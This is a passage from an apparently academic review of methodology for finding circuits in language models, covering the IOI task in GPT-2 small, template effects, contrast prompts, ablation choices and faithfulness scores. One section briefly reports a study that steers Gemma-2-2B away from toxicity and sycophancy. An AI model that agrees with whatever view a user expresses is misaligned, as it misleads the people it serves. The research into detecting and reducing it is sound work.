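Some evidence suggests that the pair matters. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt without patching. They start from the components that act directly on the answer. For each attention head they reach, they look for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending where it did. They repeat this search further back until nothing is left to trace. Their IOI prompts use 15 wordings, each in two name orders. In the order called ABBA, the indirect object comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In BABA, the subject comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

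They compared pairs of prompts using the Jaccard index of their circuits, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, and then grouped prompts with similar circuits. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two distinct groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but receives very different signals in each. On the BABA prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. On the ABBA prompt, the answer is the first of the pair, so this mechanism can't work, and the signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

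If the labels are right, on half the prompts the model relies partly on a cue that every template happens to include but the rule "drop the name that occurs twice" omits. A sentence such as "Jack went to the garden and met Kelly there, so Jack gave a basketball to" repeats the same name but has no simple pair. None of the IOI templates has this form.

The labels are weak evidence, though, because language models both proposed them from examples and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had labels that fit better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The split by name order is stronger evidence, since it depends only on which connections the circuits share. It also agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for the S-inhibition heads, where reversing the position signal did more damage than reversing the name signal.

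It would be hard to guess in advance which features of the prompts can safely be held constant. In Pythia-160M, a model about the same size as GPT-2 small, the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording of the sentence. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by template and then by language. A person would probably have expected translating a prompt to change the circuit more than swapping two names would.

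### Prompts the model gets wrong

Franco and colleagues traced circuits only for prompts on which the model gave the right name. This is a natural way to study how the model succeeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues say the usual workflow starts with a behaviour that the model performs well.

Another reason is that many scores divide by the strength of the model's own preference for the right answer, and they become erratic when that preference is weak. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a score called unfaithfulness, which is 0 when a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour exactly and 1 when it reproduces none of it. For one prompt in their data, the score was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. They show that such extreme values usually come from a near-zero denominator, not from a large difference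 between the circuit's output and the model's.

An account of a mechanism implies which prompts the model should get wrong as well as which it should get right, so discarding the errors removes part of the test. Suppose a model always answers with the first name in the prompt, but a researcher believes it answers with the name that occurs once, which is the correct answer. She writes 200 prompts and randomises the order of the names, so the correct name comes first in about 100 of them. The model gets those prompts right and the rest wrong. If she keeps only the prompts it got right, the correct name comes first in all of them, and both accounts fit every one. Dropping the errors has undone the randomisation, so the test's severity against the first-name account is back to 0.

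The minimum safeguard is for a researcher to report how many prompts she dropped, since readers would be suspicious if she had dropped half. The danger is greater when the model's errors are a modest share of its answers and seem like noise. The issue hardly arises for IOI on the original templates, because GPT-2 small makes almost no errors on them. It would matter for Pythia-70M on the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues use, where accuracy ranges from 30% to 67% depending on how common the words are.

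Errors can be the most useful part of the data. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names, the extra errors were the evidence for their account, and they would have lost that evidence if they had kept only the correct answers.

Researchers can also keep prompts on which the model has only a weak preference without letting them distort the average. Wu and colleagues recommend summing the circuit's effect over all prompts, summing the full model's effect, and only then dividing. A prompt with a weak preference then adds little to either sum. If researchers instead compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios, a single near-zero denominator can dominate the result.

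### Counting prompts and counting templates

Psychologists ran into the problem of repeated sentences half a century ago. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised studies that tested people on a short list of words. The researchers calculated whether the result would hold for new people, but wrote as if they had also shown that it would hold for new words. Tal Yarkoni (2022), in *The Generalizability Crisis*, extended the criticism to much of psychology, where researchers fix the stimuli, the task and the setting, and then draw conclusions that are much broader than what they tested.

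In a circuit study the templates are the short list. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are $k$ templates with $m$ prompts each, so that $n = km$ prompts in total. Each prompt gives a score with variance $\sigma^2$. Scores from the same template have a correlation of $r$, and scores from different templates are independent. The sum of the $m$ scores from one template then has variance

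$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

because each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of different prompts adds a covariance of $r\sigma^2$. Adding up the $k$ templates and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the overall average:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise average. With 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, $m$ is about 67. If $r$ is 0.5, the design effect is about 34 and the effective sample size is about 30.

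Generating more prompts doesn't help much. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $k/r$, which here is 15/0.5 = 30.

| Correlation within a template | 150 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 79 | 132 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The bottom row corresponds to the earlier coin-toss example with two templates, where ten prompts were worth only two.

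The IOI circuit recovered 87%, and the other figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the 87% was an average over 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the prompts are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.63 points, and the claim that the circuit recovers more than 85% on average, over sentences of this general kind, has a severity above 0.99. If correcting for the shared templates reduces the effective sample to 30, the standard error rises to 3.7 points and the severity falls to 0.71. The weaker claim that the circuit recovers more than 80% would still have a severity of 0.97. A result can therefore survive the correction, but the data support a less precise claim.

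The correlation of $r = 0.5$ is an assumption. A researcher can estimate $r$ by comparing how much scores vary between templates with how much they vary within them, and the estimate may differ from one type of score to another. The calculation also favors the IOI study, because it treats the 15 templates as independent draws from a population of sentences.

The correction depends on the claim as well as the data. If the claim is only about how the circuit performs on these 15 templates with new names in the slots, differences between templates are not a source of error, and the correct sample size is 1,000. Clark's fallacy is to use that sample size to support a broader claim that covers other templates.

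### Whether circuits change with the template

Changing the prompts can change which circuit a researcher finds, as well as how well it scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied EAP-IG, a popular automatic method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Wu and colleagues report that EAP-IG returned significantly different circuits when Méloux and colleagues drew new prompts from the same distribution, and that paraphrasing the prompts could change the circuit dramatically.

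Wu and colleagues looked for the source of each kind of instability. To study the first, variation between samples of prompts, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, a more careful way of computing the scores produced circuits that overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG. Some of the variation between samples therefore comes from a defect in the method, and researchers can reduce it.

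Paraphrasing was harder to deal with, as the results on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small show most clearly. The model should prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". The team took 1,000 prompts in many sentence forms and extracted a separate circuit for each, at a size where the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. The templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but sharing almost nothing across groups. Someone who had written templates from only one group would have found a consistent circuit and no sign that the other group existed.

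The team then applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit scored 0.07. The first prompt's circuit scored −0.22, meaning it gave the wrong form a higher probability than the right one. The reverse transfer worked fairly well. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

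The team chose this one pair of prompts to illustrate a point, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often. The two sentences also differ in structure. The verb has to agree with a noun several words back in the first sentence and with the noun just before it in the second. A model could reasonably handle these cases differently, even though a linguist might call both subject-verb agreement.

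The evidence for the other tasks is weaker. Wu and colleagues report the same dependence on templates for IOI and for Hanna and colleagues' (2023) greater-than task, in which the model must give a year later than one in the prompt. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the total, so it is less clear what those circuits represent. For greater-than, the appendix gives only one sentence form.

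They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list all the templates in which the task might appear. They also tested whether training a model with mostly zero weights would make it use one circuit for all templates, and it didn't. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits from different templates overlapped by an average of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one.

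An older result suggests that the IOI heads, at least, matter beyond the original templates. As Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise it, Nainani and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on variants of the prompt where the proposed procedure should fail, and the model used all the same components, with some additional connections. But a procedure that should have failed on those prompts can't be the whole explanation of how the model solved them. Nainani and colleagues also found that mean ablation can make the circuit look better than the full model, so a high score on the variants needs some caution.

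### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits with little overlap need not mean that the model has two mechanisms. The strongest evidence for this comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues. In their copying task, each prompt was a sequence of random words: five words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in proportion to their frequency in the training data. They found three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, and drew fresh words each time.

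They used ACDC, which automatically tests each connection in turn and removes it if replacing its signal with the one from a contrast prompt barely changes the model's output. The resulting circuits looked specialised. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands, although the gap in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 15% of all the connections ACDC selected appeared in every condition. If the team had stopped there, they could have reported separate circuits for rare and common words.

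Instead they tested whether the differences did anything. They started from the core of connections that all five conditions shared and added the connections that ACDC had found for one band only. If these connections did work specific to that band, they should have raised accuracy mainly there. They helped nearly as much everywhere:

| Model | Gain on the band they came from | Average gain on other conditions |
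|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points. In every model above 70 million parameters, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. The team also copied the internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

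They call the mismatch "phantom specialization". They argue that the model has several routes that can do the same job, and that small differences between prompts determine which ones ACDC keeps. Repeated extractions support this. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three circuits from the same band. Yet circuits did as well on prompts from another draw of the same band as on prompts from their own draw.

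To check that their analysis could have detected a real difference, the team built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token was a cue. Under one cue the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP layers damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules depended on different components. The team then ran their usual analysis on these six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In all six models, the analysis met every criterion the team had set in advance.

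This makes the test behind the main result much more severe, at least against the rival hypothesis that different bands use entirely separate mechanisms. A slight specialisation is harder to rule out, because the transfer test had 80% power only for a same-band advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It detected an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to how they ablated the rest of the model, because the advantage vanished with zero ablation and was not significant with mean ablation.

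Their figures support this only in part. Under zero ablation, the three largest models did so badly that the band-specific connections raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Pythia-160M is more informative, since the gain there was 12.7 points both on the connections' own band and on other bands. Under mean ablation, the same-band advantage in the 410-million and 1-billion models was about 7 points, larger than under zero ablation. This advantage wasn't statistically significant, but Neyman called it "a little rash" to treat such a result as showing no effect. There is strong evidence that most of the computation is common to all bands, but only weak evidence on whether a small part differs.

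The team repeated the core analysis on subject-verb agreement with another 75 circuits. Accuracy on a circuit's own band was 0.2 to 1.9 points higher than on the other bands, and the difference remained significant in only one model after correction for multiple tests.

#### Scoring connections or whole components

The study also shows that source-level scoring makes a wrong circuit hard to detect. In edge-level scoring, researchers keep only the connections that belong to the circuit and replace the signal on all the others. In source-level scoring, they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one outgoing connection in the circuit, which lets through many signals on connections outside the circuit.

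Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the core shared by all five conditions at both edge level and source level. Source-level scoring raised its accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. With that scoring only, the largest model's core would have looked nearly perfect. These figures are for the shared core alone, and the complete circuits did well at edge level too.

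Most circuit studies score at source level, according to the team. Wang and colleagues likewise kept or removed heads, not the connections between them. Their 87% score is therefore evidence about the set of 26 heads. The score would have been much the same if they had drawn some of the arrows between those heads wrongly, so support for the claimed route from duplicate token heads through S-inhibition heads to name movers has to come from path patching.

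#### How far the result reaches

The results on word frequency don't contradict those on templates, because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed which words filled the positions but kept the form of the prompt. Their closest change to the form was removing the ten distractors, and circuits transferred well across that change too. Franco and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed the sentence itself. They found different circuits, but apart from a single pair of agreement prompts, they give no comparable test of whether a circuit from one template works on another, so some of the differences between templates could be phantoms as well. The different signals that reach head 9.9 are harder to dismiss this way, because the component stays the same while its input changes.

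Another limit is that ACDC, as used here, made one decision per connection for all positions in the prompt, so two bands that used a connection at different positions would look alike. The positive control used tiny models that the team had trained for the purpose, and the team notes that this control doesn't show the method would find competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

If changing the words in a template doesn't change the mechanism, then a prompt that puts new words in an old template provides little new information about the mechanism. For claims about how the model does the task, the correlation between prompts from the same template may be close to 1, and the effective sample size may be close to the number of templates rather than the number of prompts.

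### What controlled prompts can establish

Researchers have good reason to use narrow prompts, because ordinary text varies in many ways at once and a difference between two sets of natural sentences could have many causes. Bayat Makou and colleagues wanted to study word frequency, but rare words also tend to be longer and more often have a capital letter. With raw text, they could not have told which of these caused a difference between circuits. They began with 26,863 tokens that were whole words in plain Latin letters, kept only the lowercase ones, and matched the frequency bands for length. This left 703 words in each of four bands. They had to exclude a fifth band of very rare words from the main analysis because only 97 lowercase words remained in it.

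Templates also suit patching because they keep positions lined up across prompts and let researchers build a contrast prompt that differs from the original in one known respect.

A defender of narrow prompts can argue that researchers need not claim more than their templates support. "On these 15 templates, these heads restore most of the logit difference" is a good scientific claim. The templates are the whole population of sentences for this claim, so the design effect doesn't apply. A researcher can test the claim very severely by using thousands of random names. This defence is sound, but it supports some of the four claims in the IOI study better than others.

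A narrow set of prompts doesn't undermine claims of relevance and sufficiency, because both are explicitly about "these prompts". If ablating head 9.9 lowers the logit difference on the templates, then the head matters on those templates, whichever features of the sentence it responds to. But if a study discarded the prompts the model got wrong, its claims can cover only the prompts the model gets right.

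Limiting the role claim to the templates protects it only partly, because rival claims can fit those templates equally well. For example, no IOI prompt separates "the name that occurs once" from "the name that differs from the last one mentioned" as accounts of the invented copying head. Both correctly describe what the head outputs on these templates, which leaves open which one describes how it works. Control over the prompts can also help here if the researcher varies the right feature, as Wang and colleagues did for the S-inhibition heads. They would have had trouble finding enough natural sentences for that experiment.

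A researcher who defends a narrow dataset by narrowing the claim can't then say in the paper's abstract that the circuit is how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects wherever the task arises. Evidence from Franco and colleagues suggests that even the narrower claim may need dividing, because their traces separate ABBA from BABA prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so the single circuit they describe may combine two ways of finding the name.

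## How contrast prompts and scores can hide a wrong mechanism

A test's severity depends partly on what the researcher puts in place of the activations she removes and how she turns the model's output into a number. Either choice can make a wrong account of the mechanism impossible to detect, even with better prompts.

### What a prompt and its contrast share

If an attention head produces the same output on a prompt and on its contrast prompt, patching swaps one list of numbers for an identical list, so the effect is exactly 0, however much the model relies on the head. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that handle the difference between the two politicians, but not components that establish that the answer should be a country, because the answer to both prompts is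 a country.

For the IOI task, Heimersheim and Nanda list several possible contrasts. The table adapts their list and shows only the names in each prompt.

| Contrast for "John and Mary … John" | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … Mary" | The answer's name and its place in the pair | The pair itself, and the fact that a name repeats |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | The answer's name | The answer's place, and the fact that a name repeats |
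| "Mary and John … John" | The answer's place | The answer's name, and the fact that a name repeats |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | Every name, and whether one repeats | Two names joined by "and", and the grammar |

Zhang and Nanda mostly used the contrast in the top row, which replaces the last name in the prompt with the other name. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in the bottom row. The two contrasts rule out different rival explanations.

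If a head always copies the first name in the prompt, patching it under the swap has no effect, because both prompts open with the same words and the head writes "John" each time. A clear effect under the swap therefore rules out this explanation of a head. With unrelated names, the first-name head's output changes from "John" to "Alice", so patching it does have an effect. This contrast can rule out first-name copying only if the researcher also varies the order of the names.

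Conversely, unrelated names can reveal a head that signals only that some name has occurred twice, but the swap can't.

Neither contrast separates a signal about the name ("avoid John") from a signal about its place ("avoid the first name"), because the swap changes both signals and unrelated names remove both. Contrasts like those in the middle rows can separate them by changing one signal while keeping the other fixed. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to the S-inhibition heads. All four contrasts keep two names joined by "and", so if GPT-2 small starts by finding such a pair, they would all miss a head that does only that.

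The contrast also affects which heads a search finds. With the swap, Zhang and Nanda detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and left the last name alone, most combinations of score and method found all three name movers. The earlier misses were therefore due partly to the contrast, not only to the coarseness of patching whole heads.

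A likely reason is that "Mary" appears nowhere in the new contrast prompt. Restoring an early head that marks the repeated name can't recover the answer, because later heads have no "Mary" to copy. Only restoring a head that carries the name itself can recover it.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a circuit and broad ones for confirming it. To confirm a proposed circuit, the researcher replaces all activations outside it, using prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. This is sensible advice for testing whether the circuit is sufficient. A broad contrast is less useful for testing a claim about a head's role, because it changes many things at once and any of them could explain the effect. Several narrow contrasts, each chosen to exclude a named rival explanation, test such a claim more severely.

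### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

A researcher who ablates everything outside a circuit faces the same problem, because the replacement value determines which information survives. Resampling ablation, also known as the noising form of activation patching, replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Resampling and mean ablation both preserve whatever is constant across the reference prompts, while zero ablation removes this information too.

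In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show that the choice of ablation can change whether a connection seems necessary, using a model whose mechanism is known exactly. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Resampling this connection from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the position information and makes the connection seem essential.

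The ACDC paper had used this model to compare three automatic methods for finding circuits. It treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, but the methods all used or approximated resampling ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resampling and made all three methods work on connections. All three then recovered it perfectly. The original comparison had made the methods look worse than they were because it defined the correct circuit with a different type of ablation.

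Zero ablation can also mislead. If performance falls, the ablated component may have carried needed information, or later components may have failed because their input was unlike any in training.

Zhang and Nanda found signs of such a breakdown with another crude method, adding random noise to the model's representation of the second "John". This reduced the name movers' average attention to the indirect object from 0.58 to 0.26, barely above the 0.21 they gave the subject. Head 0.10, which supposedly helps the model, now appeared to harm it. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered the full logit difference under the swap contrast (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only 0.49 under noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but a test that reverses the apparent sign of a head's contribution could easily lead researchers to label the head wrongly.

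Mean and resampling ablation stay closer to the model's usual activations, but they help the circuit in ways that are easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues computed their averages separately for each template. When they ran the 26 heads "alone", the other 118 heads still supplied their average output for that template, including any information they normally contribute about its grammar or the pair of names. The 87% score for the 26 heads with this support is good evidence about how the model chooses between names within a known sentence form, but it does not show how the model recognises that form.

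### The same circuit under different tests

Miller and colleagues also measured how much a circuit's score depends on such choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. The studies differed in which units and token positions they ablated, what values they inserted, and whether they ablated the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues then rescored the published IOI circuit, changing one feature of the test at a time.

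| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampling instead of mean ablation | Lower, though statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit's specified positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation | Steadily higher |
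| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues' own combination had scored 87%, but other combinations scored above 100% or below 0%. A score below 0% means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. A score above 100% means it favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does, which suggests that the circuit lacks something that normally reduces that margin.

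One of the high scores is especially awkward. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the most direct test ablates all other connections and positions. Under that test, the median score was well above 100%. (In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, scoring connections instead of whole components lowered the circuit's accuracy. The direction can differ because accuracy has a ceiling and the logit difference doesn't, so cutting a connection that suppresses the right name can raise it without limit.)

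Averaging over more prompts removes more of their individual peculiarities, which fits the finding that scores rise with the number of prompts and that resampling gives lower scores. Resampling is like averaging over a single prompt, which keeps all of that prompt's peculiarities. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, so some peculiarities probably remained.

Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the method. One, in a four-layer model, completes the documentation of a Python function by naming its next argument. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, this circuit scored much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting it to its specified positions also lowered its scores, which suggests that the model does relevant computation at other positions.

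The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resampling it instead gives 0%, because the contrast prompt always names an athlete from another sport, so its activations favor the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit. It does show that resampling is a harder test, since a circuit has to outweigh misleading information as well as work without the rest of the model.

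These results come from small models in 2024, and they don't establish that the IOI circuit is wrong. Some of the changes to the test also change what it measures. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given. They also say that a circuit defined by connections or positions should be tested in those same terms. For most other choices, they see no clearly correct option.

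The same difficulty arises in later studies. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores for circuits that process temporarily ambiguous sentences. A score of 1 is a perfect match, but one circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48 and one in a Gemma model scored 0.07. According to the paper, the low score suggests that the full mechanism involves many more components. Lowering the threshold for including components brought faithfulness closer to 1, but slowly and not at every step.

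In the 2025 benchmark *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues responded by fixing the contrast for every prompt, so that all methods face the same task. They note that replacing a name with a random one changes the IOI task from producing the right name to choosing between the right name and a random one. Fixing the contrast makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it doesn't make the test more severe, because every method's circuit will still lack any component that the contrast can't reveal.

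### Changing only the contrast prompts

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, ran an experiment that isolates the effect of the contrast. They look for circuits in order to steer models away from unwanted behaviour. Their components are features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They draw a connection between features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and write in similar directions. Each connection $e$ then gets a score

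$$S(e) = P(e \mid \text{target prompts}) - P(e \mid \text{contrast prompts})$$

where $P$ is the share of prompts on which the connection appears. The team keeps the 30 highest-scoring connections, averages the directions of their features within each layer, and uses these averages to steer the model.

The experiment on Gemma-2-2B kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard index between the connections found with the original contrast set and those found with the new one. Effect is the reduction in the unwanted behaviour.

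| Contrast prompts | Overlap, toxicity | Effect, toxicity | Overlap, sycophancy | Effect, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same source | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary text was useless as a contrast for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever view the user expresses. It shares too little with the target prompts, which are multiple-choice questions, so features that respond to the question format probably filled the list and crowded out those for sycophancy. The IOI swap has the opposite problem, because a contrast that shares too much with the target hides relevant components.

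Even a new draw from the same source reduced the effect to 0.014. Elsewhere, the team requires an effect of at least 0.02 because smaller ones fall within the noise. When they reshuffled the target and contrast prompts together, the effect returned to 0.073. They don't explain the weak result for the new draw.

When the toxicity experiment used general web text as the contrast, the method found almost entirely different connections, yet steering with them still worked fairly well. The two contrasts also gave moderately similar steering directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means identical. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence for any particular connection, since a very different set would probably have worked too.

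The experiment covers one model and two behaviours, and it doesn't use activation patching to find connections. Saadatinia and colleagues say their criteria only approximate causal influence. We therefore can't assume the changes would be the same size for IOI, although the results depend on the contrast for the same reason in both cases.

### What the logit difference leaves out

After choosing a contrast, a researcher needs a score. The logit difference involves only two of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the model exponentiates each one and divides by the same total, which cancels when two tokens are compared:

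$$LD = \ln\frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

The score therefore determines the odds between the names but not the probability of either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), another study of IOI, notes that the model's average logit difference of about 3.5 makes the right name roughly 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 49% and "John" 1.5%, while a circuit gives them 0.49% and 0.015%. The model and the circuit both have a logit difference of about 3.5, so the circuit gets a perfect score. But the circuit puts over 99% of its probability on other words and would almost never complete the sentence correctly.

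The logit difference can also reward damage. A circuit or patch can improve it by making the right name more likely or by making the wrong one less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this matters most when the contrast run is confident in the wrong name. Under the swap contrast, the logit difference might be −3.5 in the contrast run and +3.5 in the clean run. A patch that simply destroyed the model's preference between the names would give 0, and its normalised effect would be

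$$\frac{0 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = 0.5$$

The patch would appear to restore half the behaviour without supplying any information about the right answer. This error mostly disappears with unrelated names, because the contrast run is unlikely to score "Mary" or "John" much higher than the other before the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

### Averages that hide failure on every prompt

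Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, while a circuit scores 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. The circuit's average is 3, so it recovers 100% of the model's average, although it is wrong by 3 on every prompt. Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging also hides the error, since the average of 200% and 0% is 100%.

Let $d$ be the circuit's logit difference minus the model's on a given prompt. The average squared error splits into two parts:

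$$E[d^2] = (E[d])^2 + \text{Var}(d)$$

A ratio of averages depends only on $E[d]$, which is 0 here. The whole error of 9 comes from the variance, which the score omits.

Shi and colleagues define a faithfulness score that avoids this by averaging the absolute error on each prompt, which gives 3 in the example. Their equivalence test would not catch the problem, though. It asks whether the circuit outscores the model on about half of the prompts, and this circuit does so on exactly half. (The real IOI circuit fails that test.)

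Such a pattern could easily arise if a circuit described how the model handles one name order but not the other. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit consistently scores higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. Its recovery also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The outliers probably come from prompts on which the model has almost no preference, as Wu and colleagues found for other circuits, but such prompts can't explain the wide spread in the middle. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they want researchers to report the worst cases as well as the mean.

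### Scores that disagree

Other scores have different weaknesses. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's probabilities $P$ with the circuit's probabilities $Q$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, and it is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. For the circuit that gave "Mary" a probability of 0.49%, it would be about 2 if the other words kept their proportions, which is a clear failure even though the logit difference was a perfect match.

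| Score | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Partial shifts between the two chosen answers, in either direction | Probability lost to any other word; damage that lowers the wrong answer |
| Probability of the right answer | Probability lost to any other word | Harmful components, if the probability is already near 0 |
| Accuracy | A change in the model's top answer | Any change that leaves the top answer in place |
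| KL divergence | Any change in the output probabilities | Whether the change has anything to do with the task |

Zhang and Nanda document a case where measuring probability fails to detect a real component. Head 11.10 is a negative name mover, so restoring it should lower the probability of the right name. But after the swap, this probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, which fell short of the detection cut-off of −0.027 (two standard deviations below the mean), although measuring the logit difference did detect the head. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and both negative name movers were detectable only by logit difference.

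The choice of score can also change a conclusion about where a model recalls facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) had proposed that models recall facts about a subject mainly at the last token of its name. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL with contrast prompts about a different subject, comparing the total effect at the last token with that at the middle tokens of the name. The last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. With noise instead of a contrast prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Contrast prompts scored by probability therefore strongly support the hypothesis, while noise scored by logit difference is mild evidence against it.

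Probability scores can mislead because probability isn't proportional to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. A component that acts where probability rises steeply can therefore look decisive when it is only one of many similar contributors.

Accuracy exaggerates such thresholds further. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* evaluates patches meant to make the model name the subject instead of the indirect object, and favors a score based on the logit difference over one that counts changed answers. A patch that lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 on every prompt, an 86% reduction, would have no effect on accuracy because every answer would stay the same.

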